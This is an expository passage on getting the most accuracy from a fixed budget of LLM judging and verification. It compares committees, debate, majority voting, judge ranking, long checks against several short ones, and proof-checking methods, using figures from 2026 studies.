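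Another approach is to query a judge repeatedly on the items where its scores vary most. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026), this needed about 50,000 queries to match the accuracy of 100,000 queries spread evenly across items. But it reduces only random variation. If a judge makes the same mistake every time, its scores don't vary, so it receives few extra queries.

More checking can even make results worse. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a verifier that intervenes in a coding agent's work. The agent solved 72.28% of its tasks at 1.02 times the original cost when the verifier checked only 0.47% of its steps, but solved 67.16% when the verifier checked every step. The verifier was apparently better at detecting when a step needed attention than at choosing a replacement, so checking good steps gave it more chances to replace them with worse ones.

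### What discussion adds and what it costs

A principal could also use its budget to let the members confer. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit by giving 2,450 medical questions to copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They ran each method three times. In the open committee, five copies answered, read each other's answers and answered again. For the evidence board, a program pooled the evidence from five separate answers and removed any sign of who had written it or which answer it supported. In both cases, a final judge chose the answer.

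| Method | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to one answer |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 39.88% | 1.00 |
| Majority of five, no discussion | 41.06% | 4.96 |
| Evidence board | 41.89% | 6.07 |
| Open committee | 42.20% | 10.73 |

The committee used more than twice as many tokens as the majority vote and gained 1.14 percentage points. The board gained 0.83 points with about a fifth more tokens, which looks more efficient, but the 95% interval for its gain runs from slightly below zero to 1.74.

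At least one of the first answers was often right even when the final answer was wrong. Picking a right first answer whenever there was one would have scored 13 to 14 points higher than the five-member methods. When the most common first answer was wrong but a minority had the right one, the committee still chose the most common answer in 73.25% of cases, and the board in 59.61%.

Changing who talked to whom made little difference. Ji and colleagues compared a star, in which everyone communicates through one central member, with a ring, a hierarchy and a group where everyone reads everything. All four had similar accuracy and used about eight or nine times as many tokens as a single answer. More than 90% of discussions ended after one round. Forcing them to continue for six rounds raised token use to between 33 and 49 times that of a single answer, without a consistent gain.

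Having a judge rank the answers by their reasoning was more useful. On 81,390 stored sets of eight answers to questions from five benchmarks, majority voting was right 63.8% of the time. Giving more weight to the answers that the judge ranked highly raised this to almost 71%. Simply taking the judge's first choice helped most in small sets, beating majority voting by 13.5 points with two answers but showing no measurable advantage with 14 or more. It also did worse than voting when most of the answers were right. On the hardest questions, where right answers were rarest, the judge tended to rank right answers below wrong ones. In all these experiments the models answered questions themselves, so the results may not apply exactly to panels that approve or reject someone else's work.

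### One long check or several short ones?

To compare depth with breadth in the running example, suppose the principal can use the same budget to run either three short checks, each with an accuracy of 0.7, or one check three times as long. If the short checks' errors are independent, their majority is right 78.4% of the time, so the long check is better only if its accuracy is higher than that. If the three evaluators share one signal on 40% of items, their majority is right only 75.0% of the time, which lowers the accuracy the long check needs.

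How much a longer check helps depends on how quickly its returns diminish. *NOVA* (2026) models the rate of wrong approvals as proportional to *w*^(−*a*), where *w* is the computing spent on a check and a larger *a* means that extra computing helps more. If both kinds of error start at 30% and follow this formula, tripling the budget reduces them to 17.3% with *a* = 0.5, but only to 24.1% with *a* = 0.2. The long check is better if *a* is above about 0.30 when the short checks are independent, or above about 0.17 when they share signals as described. A principal can estimate *a* by running one evaluator on the same labelled items twice, once with a short budget and once with a long one.

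Experiments that hold computing fixed mostly favour a single model over a group. Tran and Kiela tested several models on questions that require combining facts, and compared single models with groups that divided the same budget of reasoning tokens. Single models were the best, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest. With 500 tokens, for example, they averaged 39.0% and debating pairs 38.0%. The smallest budget, 100 tokens, was too small for useful reasoning, and single models averaged 29.0% to the debating pairs' 37.0%. Tran and Kiela argue that members' messages to one another can't contain more information about the answer than the material they came from, so dividing the work can only lose information. Groups can still catch up when a single model makes poor use of a long or confusing text. The comparison is not exactly equal, because some models did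 not use the budgets they were given.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies and found that groups of communicating models were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than alternatives that used several separate answers or a matched budget. Groups had beaten a single quick answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they lost that advantage against several separate answers. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, so the average may not be typical. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, a debate among five copies of a model used as many tokens as about 22 separate answers, partly because the copies had to read each other's messages. The debate was right 56.7% of the time. A vote among 16 separate answers used fewer tokens and was right 58.1% of the time, though the difference in accuracy is small enough to be chance.

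One evaluator that keeps working can also be cheaper than a panel, since each new panel member has to read the item again. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a verifier that works through a task in many small steps in one workspace. Between 86% and 91% of its input was text the provider had already processed, which it charged for at a lower rate. With Claude Opus 4.8, the verifier cost $3.92 per task, about half the cost of majority voting.

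The case for using several evaluators is stronger when wrong approvals do much more harm than wrong rejections. Suppose they are ten times as harmful and half of all items are faulty. If the principal uses three independent short checks and approves an item only when all three approve it, 2.7% of faulty items get through. One long check would need to be about 91.6% accurate to do as little expected harm, compared with 78.4% when the two mistakes are equally bad. This advantage also depends on independence. If the three evaluators share a signal on 40% of items, they unanimously approve 13.6% of faulty ones, and the principal would do better to reject everything.

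Members that almost never object make a unanimity rule useless. An early pipeline for *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* required three judges to agree, but two of them approved 99% and 92% of items. The third approved 36%, so it made nearly all the decisions. The developers replaced the panel after testing candidate judges on items with planted defects. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) use a small labelled set to identify judges that add nothing to the others, judges that improve the whole panel, and specialists that help only on certain items. The principal can then stop paying for the first kind and use the specialists only on the items where they help.

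A principal can also use different checks for different purposes. Nie and colleagues found that asking a model for more votes on the same proof soon stopped helping. Their method divides a proof into smaller and smaller parts, asks a model to look for errors in each, and then has it check every proposed error several times. The method rejects the proof if even one serious error is confirmed. At every token budget they tested, it rejected more invalid proofs than voting did.

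Nie and colleagues compared the methods at settings that wrongly rejected at most 5% of valid proofs. On research-level problems, voting rejected 35.9% of invalid proofs and the new method rejected 58.0%. If one proof in ten is valid, an expert who reads everything that passes would read about 7.1 proofs for each valid one after voting, and 5.0 after the new method. They chose the rejection thresholds on the same proofs they used to measure performance, so a principal should expect somewhat smaller savings on new work.
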